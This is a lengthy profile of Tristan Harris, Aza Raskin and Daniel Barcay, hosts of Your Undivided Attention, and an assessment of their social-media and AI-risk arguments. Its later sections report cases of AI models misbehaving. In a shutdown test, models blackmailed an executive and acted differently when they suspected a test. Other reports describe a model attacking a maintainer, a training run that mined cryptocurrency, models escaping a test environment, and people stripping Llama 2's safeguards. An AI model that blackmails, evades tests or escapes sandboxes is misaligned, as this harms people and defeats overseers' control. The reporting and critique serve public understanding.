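# The hosts of Your Undivided Attention: Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay on AI risk

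## Who the three hosts are and what each does

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit that presses technology companies to design products around people's interests rather than the time people spend on them. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in San Francisco in 2018. CHT trains product designers, briefs lawmakers and makes a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. In 2024 it had 17 staff, took in $3.6 million and spent $6.3 million. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention* lists a trailer in April 2019 and a first full episode on June 10 of that year, an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll about how slot machines keep people gambling. By November 2021 listeners had downloaded the show 10 million times. Its main subject was social media until the spring of 2023, when AI largely replaced it.

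Harris and Raskin have hosted the podcast since it began, and Daniel Barcay joined them in 2024. All three worked in the technology industry before they criticized it. Harris and Raskin designed user interfaces, while Barcay built mapping and data systems and managed the teams behind them. None of them became known for AI research, although Barcay did some work on machine learning at Google and Raskin's project on animal communication depends on it. They can speak from experience about how companies build and sell products, but they rely much more on other people's accounts of what advanced AI systems will be able to do.

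### Tristan Harris

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and has traced his interest in persuasion to the magic tricks he practiced as a child. He studied computer science at Stanford University, interned at Apple, and began a master's degree in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, but dropped out. One of his teachers was B. J. Fogg, who ran Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab. At Stanford he also helped build a demonstration app with Mike Krieger, who later founded Instagram with Kevin Systrom, one of Harris's classmates. Harris later held some of the people he knew and some of the methods he studied there responsible for a great deal of harm.

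In 2007 Harris started Apture, whose software let readers look up a term without leaving the web page they were on. Google bought Apture in 2011, and he later worked on Inbox, an email app.

Harris began his career as a critic inside Google. In February 2013 he wrote a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention," and shared it with a few coworkers. They passed it on, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually viewed it. The slides described psychological weaknesses that designers could use to hook people. Harris wrote that Google, Apple and Facebook should "feel an enormous responsibility" to keep humanity from spending its days buried in a smartphone. He was appealing to his colleagues' consciences. He did not call for a law, and he was not yet arguing that the companies' business model made good behavior unlikely.

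Harris's title at Google was "design ethicist," a post few companies had. According to the Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*, a speaker biography, he spent three years on a framework for deciding when it is ethical for a product to influence what its billions of users think and do. The World Economic Forum's *Tristan Harris* lists sleight of hand, linguistics, cult psychology and behavioral economics among the fields where he looked for ideas. Speaker biographies tend to flatter, but even these describe research rather than any authority over what Google released. When Google announced well-being features for Android phones in May 2018, more than two years after Harris had left, the journalist Casey Newton traced them to the 2013 slides.

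By then Harris had begun making the argument outside Google. In December 2014, at a TEDx event in Brussels, he introduced "Time Well Spent," the idea that designers should serve people's needs and values instead of maximizing minutes of use. He had developed it with James Williams, another Google employee, and Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of CouchSurfing. Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* credits both men as co-founders of the movement of that name. Harris left Google in December 2015 to work on the campaign, which became CHT in 2018.

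The phrase caught on quickly. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced a major change to Facebook and said he wanted time on the site to be "time well spent." That June, Apple introduced Screen Time, a tool for tracking and limiting phone use. It is unclear how much of a victory this was, because a company can adopt a slogan, and even add a timer, while still earning money from advertising that depends on attention.

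Harris is now "Co-Founder & President" of the Center for Humane Technology, according to its *Tristan Harris* page, and in practice its most visible spokesman. He testified before committees of the US Congress in 2019, 2020 and 2021, mainly on persuasive design, deception and social media algorithms. In September 2023, he and Raskin spoke at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg also attended. They later told listeners what it had been like to criticize Meta's language model with Zuckerberg in the room. Harris gave a TED talk on AI in April 2025 and appeared on several television programs and podcasts that year. In 2026, Harris and Raskin reported on *Your Undivided Attention* from Reykjavik, where leaders had gathered to discuss AI in the room where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1986.

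### Aza Raskin

Raskin is the son of Jef Raskin, an interface expert on Apple's original Macintosh project, and at ten he gave a talk on interfaces with his father. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics from the University of Chicago. The Great Simplification's *AI, The Shape of Language, and Earth's Species* describes him as a mathematician and dark matter physicist by training, but he has spent most of his career on software design.

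In 2005 Raskin founded Humanized, where he continued his father's work and created Enso, a program that people controlled by typing commands in words. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, hired Humanized's staff in 2008 and made him head of user experience at Mozilla Labs, its research arm. He became creative lead for Firefox in 2010. At Mozilla he designed Tab Candy, which let people arrange open web pages in groups on a surface instead of in a single row. He left at the end of 2010 to start Massive Health, a company that applied design to health, and Jawbone bought it in 2013. He also invented infinite scroll, which he has come to regret. Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet* introduces him as its inventor.

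Raskin's other organization is the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses machine learning to decode animal communication. He has said it was founded in 2017, but the Center for Humane Technology corrected this to 2018 in the notes to its *Talking With Animals... Using AI* (2023).

The method borrows from work on human translation. A program reads a very large amount of text and gives each word a position in a space with many dimensions, placing words that people use in similar ways close together. The distances and directions between words reflect how their meanings relate. Together, the positions form a shape something like a cloud. The clouds for different human languages can be similar enough for a second program to match their words without a dictionary, by rotating one cloud until it lies over the other and pairing the words that line up.

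For animals, researchers would start with recordings. A model learns which sounds tend to occur together or in similar circumstances, and builds a cloud from those patterns. Researchers can then look for places where the cloud has the same shape as one for a human language. Center for Humane Technology wrote in the 2023 episode notes that this kind of matching would "soon" make it possible to translate animal languages.

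That "soon" assumes that the cloud for whale communication has a shape similar to the cloud for a human language. French and English speakers have similar bodies and talk about many of the same things, which is a good reason to expect their clouds to match. Whales share some of our experience (they have young, eat and keep company), but much of their life has no obvious human counterpart. The method can't match any parts that have none. A model might also find similar shapes that don't have similar meanings, and without a dictionary researchers would need some independent check, such as watching how animals respond.

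CHT made a more definite forecast about imitation. It said the Earth Species Project would produce synthetic animal calls that no one could tell from real ones within 12 to 36 months of May 2023. Imitation is easier than translation, since a model can convincingly continue a sequence of calls even if nobody, including its makers, knows what they mean. The longer deadline passed in May 2026. That month the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026) introduced Raskin as someone who imagines birds voting and dolphins represented in court, and thinks this is not far off. Those hopes are as much about law and politics as about machine learning, since a better translation model would not by itself give a dolphin legal standing.

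Raskin presented the project on the podcast less than two months after he and Harris gave *The AI Dilemma*, the talk that moved their public work to AI. CHT opens its notes to the episode by insisting that "we are not anti-AI." One hope for the project was that conservationists might one day warn a whale to dive before a ship strikes it. Another was that people who could understand other species might feel a stronger duty to care for them.

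In the same notes, CHT warned that the technology would give power to poachers and tour operators, who both want to attract animals. Once one operator can call whales to the boat, the others have a reason to do the same, and CHT feared a race that "could end in tragedy." This is a small example of what the hosts call a race dynamic, in which each competitor cuts corners for fear that a rival will do so first and win. Raskin thinks AI can do something wonderful, but he expects competition to spoil it unless somebody sets limits.

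His own project faces that problem too. The Great Simplification describes the Earth Species Project as open-source, meaning it publishes its tools for others to use and modify. This is a great help to conservation researchers with little money, but it is hard to see how it would keep poachers from using the tools. In a November 2023 episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, two guests discussed the same dilemma in deciding whether companies should release the workings of powerful AI models to everyone.

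### Daniel Barcay

Barcay came to CHT as an engineer and manager. He earned a computer science degree from Pomona College in 2006, and Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Barcay* describes his career after that. He started as a software engineer at Google, where he helped build Google Earth and the location-sharing service Latitude, and did research on machine learning. He then became chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund, where he worked on models to predict movements in global markets. After that he was a product vice president at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth daily from satellites. His teams there built a platform that customers used to extract information from the images. He also held a research fellowship at Antikythera, a program on the philosophy and politics of computing at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.

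Barcay became executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) in March 2024, according to The Org's *Daniel Barcay*. CHT's two best-known figures, both founders, were already its public voices. Barcay soon became one too, speaking on the podcast and in interviews about subjects including AI companions.

Barcay was hosting within about two months. In Center for Humane Technology's *War is a Laboratory for AI with Paul Scharre* (2024), released on May 23, he and Harris interviewed a former Army Ranger who had helped the US Department of Defense write its policy on AI in weapons. In July they interviewed the biologist Kevin Esvelt about the danger that AI could help people make biological threats, and in August they spoke with a historian and a journalist about how technology companies lobby in Washington. Barcay also interviewed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus without Harris.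 According to My Podcast Data, Marcus defended his skepticism of generative AI while arguing that society is unprepared even for the systems it already has. Marcus was a useful guest because he accepts many of CHT's worries about harm but rejects much of the excitement about AI's progress.

### Who hosts and who runs CHT now

By June 2024, the Apple Podcasts entry for the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* listed Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay as co-hosts. Podnews' directory entry still credited all three in February 2026, as did an archive page on the Center's website in May. By the end of November 2026, the Center's main podcast page listed only Harris and Raskin. The change probably came between May and November, but it may have been earlier because archive pages can stay out of date.

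Barcay has also stepped down as executive director. Julie Guirado now holds the post, as the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) confirms in *Julie Guirado*. She was previously chief operating officer, and her work included connecting CHT's public communications with its policy and litigation efforts. Barcay reportedly handed over the post in February 2026 and became a senior fellow, but in April his biography on CHT's website still had the old title. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy called Raskin CHT's president in May 2026, but CHT gives that title to Harris.

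The hosts do not all appear in every episode. Raskin hosted the July 2024 conversation with the neuroscientist Anil Seth on whether AI could become conscious, and Harris spoke with the psychotherapist Esther Perel about artificial intimacy. Other people sometimes fill in. The journalist Laurie Segall hosted a February 2024 episode on deepfake pornography, and Imran Khan hosted a recent one on measuring how safely AI models deal with children.

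The producers also publish corrections to the hosts' claims. In October 2023 Raskin said that Altman expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks, in four years, but Altman had said ten. A month earlier Harris had said that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could not find security flaws in code. It could, although its successor GPT-4 was much better at it. Both errors made AI's advance look faster or more abrupt than it was. Other errors were understatements, such as when Harris said that 41 attorneys general were taking legal action against Meta instead of 42.

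## From social media to AI: the argument from incentives

Harris and Raskin make the same argument about AI that they made about social media. They argue that how a company makes money predicts what its product will do to people better than its designers' hopes do. Social media companies sell attention, so they compete to capture it. The hosts think anyone who looked closely at that competition could have foreseen compulsive use, outrage and harm to children. They see AI companies as being in a faster race for a bigger prize. If they are right, harm from AI is also foreseeable unless somebody changes the incentives.

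Harris often sums this up with a line from the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." He repeated it in April 2026 on *Making Sense*, the podcast of Sam Harris (no relation), and added that people could have predicted the direction social media would take, but not everything about it (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). That limit is sensible, because advertising revenue gives a company a reason to keep people scrolling, but we can't tell from that how well it will succeed or how much the scrolling will hurt anyone.

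### Congress and The Social Dilemma

In 2013 Harris appealed to his colleagues' consciences. By June 2019, when he testified at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), he had concluded that only outside pressure would make the companies change. In his statement he described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem." A company first makes its app work like a slot machine, so that pulling down to refresh might bring a reward. Then it adds likes and follower counts, and people start craving attention from one another. Companies then compete to build the algorithm that best predicts which video will keep each person watching.

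Harris asked the senators to apply fiduciary law to platforms, which obliges professionals such as lawyers to act in the interest of the people who confide in them. He argued that platforms know more about their users than a therapist does and profit from using that knowledge against them. He also wanted the government to set rules that would make companies compete to strengthen people.

Harris's *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm* (2020), a written statement for a House hearing that January, compares the platforms to nuclear power plants. He thought telling parents to manage social media alone was as unreasonable as expecting a plant's neighbors to buy their own radiation detectors. He asked for new laws that would hold platforms to public standards, as with other infrastructure. In April 2021, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Facebook,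 Twitter and YouTube executives also testified, he said that removing bad posts would not fix a business model that rewards division. He urged senators to address the model itself and to support technology that would strengthen open societies in their competition with China.

Between the two later hearings, Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a documentary in which Harris is the central figure and other former technology workers describe what they built. In its acted scenes, three men representing an algorithm sit in a control room and choose what a teenage boy will see next. By March 2023, the film had reached 100 million people, according to the introduction to a talk by Harris and Raskin. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that the film portrays software as having a mind and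 treats it as the proven cause of problems that have many causes. The control room scenes explain prediction well, but they suggest malice, which Harris's own argument does not require.

Harris has overstated how accurate his and Raskin's predictions were. He said on *Making Sense* that "literally everything" they had warned of came true. But in his 2020 statement he wrote that, unless government acted, competition for attention would lead to market collapse and near-permanent civil disorder, and the United States has so far had neither. After the 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google, he said that he and Raskin had laid out the incentives in 2013, but the 2013 slides were his alone and did not yet blame the business model. He had the full argument by 2019, when he was largely explaining harms that people were already reporting.

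### Infinite scroll in court

Raskin made part of this argument under oath in Santa Fe in February 2026. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 under a state law on unfair trade practices, which let him avoid Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. His investigators had created profiles of fictional children and recorded the sexual approaches those accounts received.

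In *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal* (2026), from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), Raskin recounted testifying as a fact witness, which meant he could describe what he had made but could not give expert opinions about its effects. He had made infinite scroll, which loads more material as a reader nears the bottom of a page, so there is never a natural place to stop. Meta's lawyers objected whenever he turned to incentives. One of them pointed out that somebody else had published the idea of infinite scroll a couple of months before him, and Raskin answered that this would relieve him of some guilt. He was able to read aloud from a 2018 fundraising document setting out CHT's views on harm to teenagers and democracy, because Meta had kept a copy and the judge admitted it.

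In March the jury found Meta liable and set damages at $375 million. Raskin said this was the legal maximum, at $5,000 for each person counted, which works out to 75,000 people. That same month a California jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and failed to warn users about addictive design. A young woman had brought that case, saying their products had damaged her mental health. Raskin expected appeals in both cases.

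Raskin and Harris cared less about the money than about what the New Mexico court might order Meta to change. Raskin suggested delaying page loads by one or two tenths of a second, with the court lengthening or shortening the delay depending on how well the company behaved. Users would barely notice it, but he expected fewer of them to stay. The penalty would apply his theory of incentives by reducing engagement, which Meta tries hardest to increase.

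The internal documents at the trial are better evidence for that theory than the verdict is. As the hosts recounted them on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, a Meta vice president asked in 2019 for 24 more staff to study problematic use and build tools against it, and the company refused. In a 2020 chat, an employee described child safety as "an explicit non-goal" for that half of the year. The hosts chose the worst passages, and Meta was not there to answer. Still, the exchanges suggest that people inside the company saw a harm and that other goals came first, which is what we would expect if the argument is right.

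### Does social media harm teenagers?

Harris told the Senate in 2019 and the House in 2020 that "high depressive symptoms" among girls aged 13 to 18 had risen 170% between 2010 and 2017. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom he cited in 2020, holds social media largely responsible. Teenagers' mental health worsened as smartphones spread, but timing alone cannot prove that social media was the cause.

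In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his allies replied that this average mixes television with Instagram and boys with girls, and so hides a stronger link among girls who use social media heavily. The psychologist Candice Odgers, one of Haidt's main critics, argues that causation may also run the other way, since young people who are already struggling may spend more time online.

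Experiments help establish the direction of causation. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, found that well-being improved slightly among adults paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. But a person who leaves alone still lives among people who stayed. Harris told the House that once most of a school is on an app, a parent who forbids it isolates the child. If the harm comes from everyone using social media at once, studies that compare individuals could miss much of it.

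Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got around that problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so the researchers could compare campuses that already had it with campuses still waiting. Students' mental health got worse after it arrived. This is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, but it doesn't fit Harris's explanation well. Facebook had no news feed for most of that period, so competition between algorithms cannot have caused that harm. The researchers suspected that students suffered from comparing themselves with their peers.

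The verdicts do not settle this dispute because neither jury had to decide what social media does to the average teenager, or how much of the national rise in depression it caused. The California jury decided whether two companies had wronged one woman, and the New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had broken a consumer law, in a case largely about sexual predators. A product with a tiny average effect can still badly injure some of its users, and a civil claim usually has to be only more likely true than not.

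### The AI Dilemma

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people at AI companies called Harris and Raskin, as Harris recalled on The Great Simplification. According to The Singju Post's transcript, the callers were friends of his in the industry. They told him that a large jump in AI's abilities was coming, that governments were not ready and that competition between the companies was out of control. Harris wondered why they needed him when others had worked on AI safety for a decade, and decided that those people's policy papers were not leading to action.

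At a conference of effective altruists in 2015, Harris was annoyed that people were worrying about a hypothetical AI while a real one, social media, was already doing damage. He now says he was "really wrong" to dismiss them. The calls are still weak evidence for anyone who did not hear them, because Harris has described the callers only in general terms, and insiders who phone a well-known critic of technology are likely to be more worried than other insiders.

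He and Raskin interviewed AI researchers and turned what they heard into *The AI Dilemma*, which they gave in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Harris and Raskin built it on three rules:

1. A new technology creates new responsibilities. Americans did not need a legal right to privacy, for instance, until cameras became common.
2. If the technology gives power to whoever has it, it starts a race.
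3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because none of them can stop it alone.

They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. Its algorithms only chose which posts to show, but in their view that was enough to cause addiction and weaken democracy. The second contact was generative AI, which makes new text, images and sound.

Raskin said progress had sped up because, since 2017, researchers had been able to treat many kinds of data as language. A model learns from text by predicting missing words, and it can learn in the same way to predict the missing part of an image, a sound or a strand of DNA. Fields that once had separate textbooks now shared a technique, so an improvement in one could help the others. The examples in the talk included a system that used brain scans to reconstruct what people were looking at, and one that used Wi-Fi signals bouncing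 around a room to locate the people in it. Raskin had asked a language model to find a flaw in some email software and write code to exploit it, and it did. Another program could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio.

He also told the audience that experts were underestimating the pace. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to score 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems within four years, but it passed 50% in less than one.

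The example closest to their earlier work on social media came from Snapchat, which had just added a chatbot. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl going away with a man 18 years older. The bot told her it sounded like fun and suggested candles for her first sexual experience. We can't know from one conversation how often this happened, but it fits their account of companies releasing products before testing them properly. In an NBC interview, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Harris said ChatGPT had worked like a starting gun for the rest of the industry.

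Yet the comparison with social media is looser than the phrase "first contact" suggests. The hosts say a feed does harm because its makers tuned it to maximize engagement. But in the talk, Harris said the new models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly." He feared what people would do with the models' abilities, from scams to cyberattacks. He and Raskin did predict a "race to intimacy" between chatbots, which would repeat the old pattern, but most of their examples depended on companies hurrying to release models. Companies do not always hurry. Sam Harris pointed out in April 2026 that Anthropic had just withheld a model from the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and had given it to selected companies instead. The hosts' third rule allows for this, since one company's restraint does not stop the others, but such exceptions make incentives a poor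 guide to what any single company will do.

### Two claims that traveled

Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI." He asked whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10%.

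Only 162 people answered that question. Weiss-Blatt called Harris's claim false and repeated the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that just 81 people had given 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt also objected that the survey had not been peer reviewed and that its funders were already worried about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar suspicions about funding and framing.

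Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey software assigned questions at random, so the few who saw this one were a random sample of participants. The invitation did not mention risk. In the 2023 survey, among people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was 5%, the same as for respondents overall.

That larger survey is now the better source. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents and was published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. This time 661 of them answered the question about control, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. On a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 38% did.

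Harris did not invent the number, and it held up when many more people answered, but he was wrong to shorten the question. People can lose control of their future without dying out, and respondents did not have to say which they meant. Grace and colleagues also describe a separate 2022 study that asked only about extinction by 2100. AI experts there gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The plane comparison is also flawed, because aircraft engineers have crash records and test results while AI researchers were making educated guesses. Some insiders give higher estimates. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, giving his own view, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

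The chemistry claim is weaker. Harris said that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT had given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies. Later that month, Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. The Daily Beast's *Senator Chris Murphy's ChatGPT Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready* cites an unnamed source who said Murphy got this from Harris and Raskin.

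Mitchell replied to Murphy that every sentence of his description was wrong. As she explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), ChatGPT does not decide what to learn, and its training data contained plenty of chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that his critics were bullying lawmakers away from regulation. Mitchell found this odd, since she also wanted more transparency and accountability from AI companies.

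She was right about how the model learned. Harris and Raskin could have made the better point that a company can release a general model without knowing how good it is at chemistry, because nobody set out to build a chemistry program. That is a reason to test models before release. Saying that models "taught themselves" implies that a machine has plans of its own, which the two men had said elsewhere in the talk they did not mean. Knowing a lot of chemistry is also far from being able to make a weapon.

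### Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate

Harris and Mark Zuckerberg argued about that gap between knowledge and ability at the Senate's closed AI forum on September 13, 2023. Harris said that CHT had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta had let anyone download, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet.

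Harris and Zuckerberg were talking about different things. Harris was right that a company loses control of its safeguards once outsiders can alter the model, and cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg was asking whether the model gave anyone an ability they did not already have. A convincing set of instructions does not show that it did, because the instructions might be wrong, or a beginner might not be able to follow them.

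Hong and colleagues tested this kind of help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models, and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks. The result favors Zuckerberg's position for beginners using mid-2025 models. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it did not test what trained biologists could do with the same help. The models have improved a great deal since then.

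## Loss of control, jobs and AI companions: the warnings since 2025

In 2023 Harris mostly feared what people would do with AI, but by late 2025 he was spending at least as much time on what AI might do without being told to. He warns of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or switch off an AI system.

Harris set out the argument at length on November 27, 2025, on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. An AI model is useful because it can work out what to do in situations its makers never planned for. For the same reason, its makers can't list in advance everything it will do. Harris compares control to a strategy game. To keep someone in a room, you have to think of the exits before they do, and nobody can do that against someone who thinks much further ahead. This argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, so Harris also offers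 evidence that existing models work against the people in charge of them.

### The blackmail experiment

His best-known example, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), comes from Anthropic. The company gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude wrote to him and threatened to tell his wife and superiors.

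Anthropic then tried the scenario on 16 models from several developers and published the results in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Harris told Bartlett that all the leading models did it between 79% and 96% of the time, which is true of those five models but not of all 16. OpenAI's o3 misread the original scenario and chose blackmail 9% of the time in a version Anthropic adapted for it.

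When Harris described the experiment to people at the White House, some answered that the researchers had coaxed the model and would have kept adjusting the story until it misbehaved. Anthropic conceded part of this. In its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it said that it had deliberately left the models few options besides blackmail and failure, and that it knew of no such case outside a test. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But nobody had told the models to blackmail the executive, and most people would want an office assistant that never does so, even when it has few other options.

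Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where it treated it as a test. This makes it hard to dismiss the result as role-play. It also makes later good behavior harder to trust, because a model may behave better when its reasoning treats the situation as a test.

Harris has described the later results fairly. In Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), he told listeners that Claude 4.5 blackmailed less often than earlier models but recognized tests more often, so it might have behaved better only because it was being tested. He made a similar point on *Making Sense* in April 2026, arguing that a trustworthy AI would look identical from the outside to a deceptive one waiting for its chance, and that the methods for examining a model's internal workings are improving more slowly than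 the models.

He is right that a low score on a test the model recognizes proves little. But on this view, no amount of good behavior in tests could count against his warning. Knowing how the improvement came about helps in judging it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the training did not closely resemble the test. Training on cases similar to the test also reduced misbehavior on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits. So developers can reduce this kind of behavior, but they can also fool themselves by training a model to pass the test.

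### Outside the fictional company

The objection about contrived scenarios is weaker against a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

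The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so this was not the system ordinary customers were using. Unlike the model in the blackmail story, this one was not acting to preserve itself. But it still harmed a stranger's interests while pursuing a task, even though it had recognized that it shouldn't. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, so Harris's question remains open.

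Harris and Raskin cite a case from the Chinese technology company Alibaba in which nobody was testing for misbehavior. On *Making Sense*, Harris recounted how Alibaba's security team noticed odd network traffic and traced it to a model still in training. The model had opened a connection to the outside world and started mining cryptocurrency. Harris considers this behavior spontaneous, since power and resources help with almost any goal. Raskin goes further in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, where he says the model wanted the money to buy itself more processors, though the network traffic shows only what the model did.

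Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026) carried an interview with Harris on September 19, 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with people's lives. On October 8, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris said the AI race would change once people were more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. He thinks an incident in July should have had that effect. OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Listen* (2026), OpenAI called this the most severe misaligned activity it had found in its models.

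Harris told Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast* that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of data from the incident, which one person would need 66 million years to read. The reading time is roughly right for someone who reads day and night, if all the data is text. He argued that only AI can examine that much material, so people are relying on AI systems they don't trust to check others they don't trust. Investigators can search and sample the data without reading it all, but they would still need some way to know what the AI had missed.

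### AI that improves AI

On Masters of Scale in 2026, Raskin warned that AI could speed up its own development. He argued that a company able to automate coding can soon automate an AI researcher, which builds a better AI, which makes a better researcher, and so on. "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI," he said. He warned that the first company to do this could gain a lead that no rival could close, and use it to break into competitors' systems and shut down their models. Harris described a similar scenario to Bartlett, in which OpenAI replaces a few thousand human researchers with 100 million copies of an artificial one.

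The first step has largely happened. Raskin said that people he knows in the labs hardly write code anymore. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But writing code is only part of research. In a September post, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

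The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, drew on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

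So AI does make better AI, as Raskin says, but this may not lead to an explosion. Doubling the speed of progress once would be a large gain, but in a runaway process each improvement has to make the next one easier to find. Experiments also need computing power, and somebody has to decide which results matter. In the *Ask Us Anything* episode, Raskin told a listener that AI need not level off at human ability, because programs for games like Go surpassed people by playing against themselves. Unlike Go, a lot of research has no rule for deciding what counts as success, which may be why METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks.

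A runaway lead also requires the leader to speed up more than its rivals do. METR looked at just one company, and if several labs get the same help from their models, the whole field could accelerate without any lab pulling far ahead.

### The two-year warning, a year later

Bartlett titled his episode "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes." Harris gave a wider range in the interview, saying that most people in the industry expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, in two to ten years at the latest. A few weeks earlier he had cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

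In October 2026, Harris told Kantrowitz that people at the labs believed AI could take over its own development within 3 to 12 months. The end of that range is October 2027, just inside Bartlett's two years. The predicted date has therefore not moved later, despite the reputation AI predictions have for doing so.

Events in the first year have mostly supported Harris's warning. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. But the company based that decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. People still direct the research, and nobody has publicly shown a system that improves itself in a closed loop. The warning is also hard to disprove, since "everything changes" could describe almost any eventful year.

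Harris is mainly reporting what insiders believe. As with the phone calls he received in January 2023, listeners can't check how many people he asked or exactly what they told him. He told Kantrowitz that 1,300 lab employees were saying they wanted to slow down. In the statement they signed in July, according to *Listen*, they asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development but did not call for a pause.

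### Jobs and the intelligence curse

Harris expects AI to put far more people out of work than earlier machines did. Tractors replaced farm labor, but people could move into other kinds of work. A general AI would take over finance, marketing and programming at about the same time, and it could learn a new occupation faster than a laid-off worker could.

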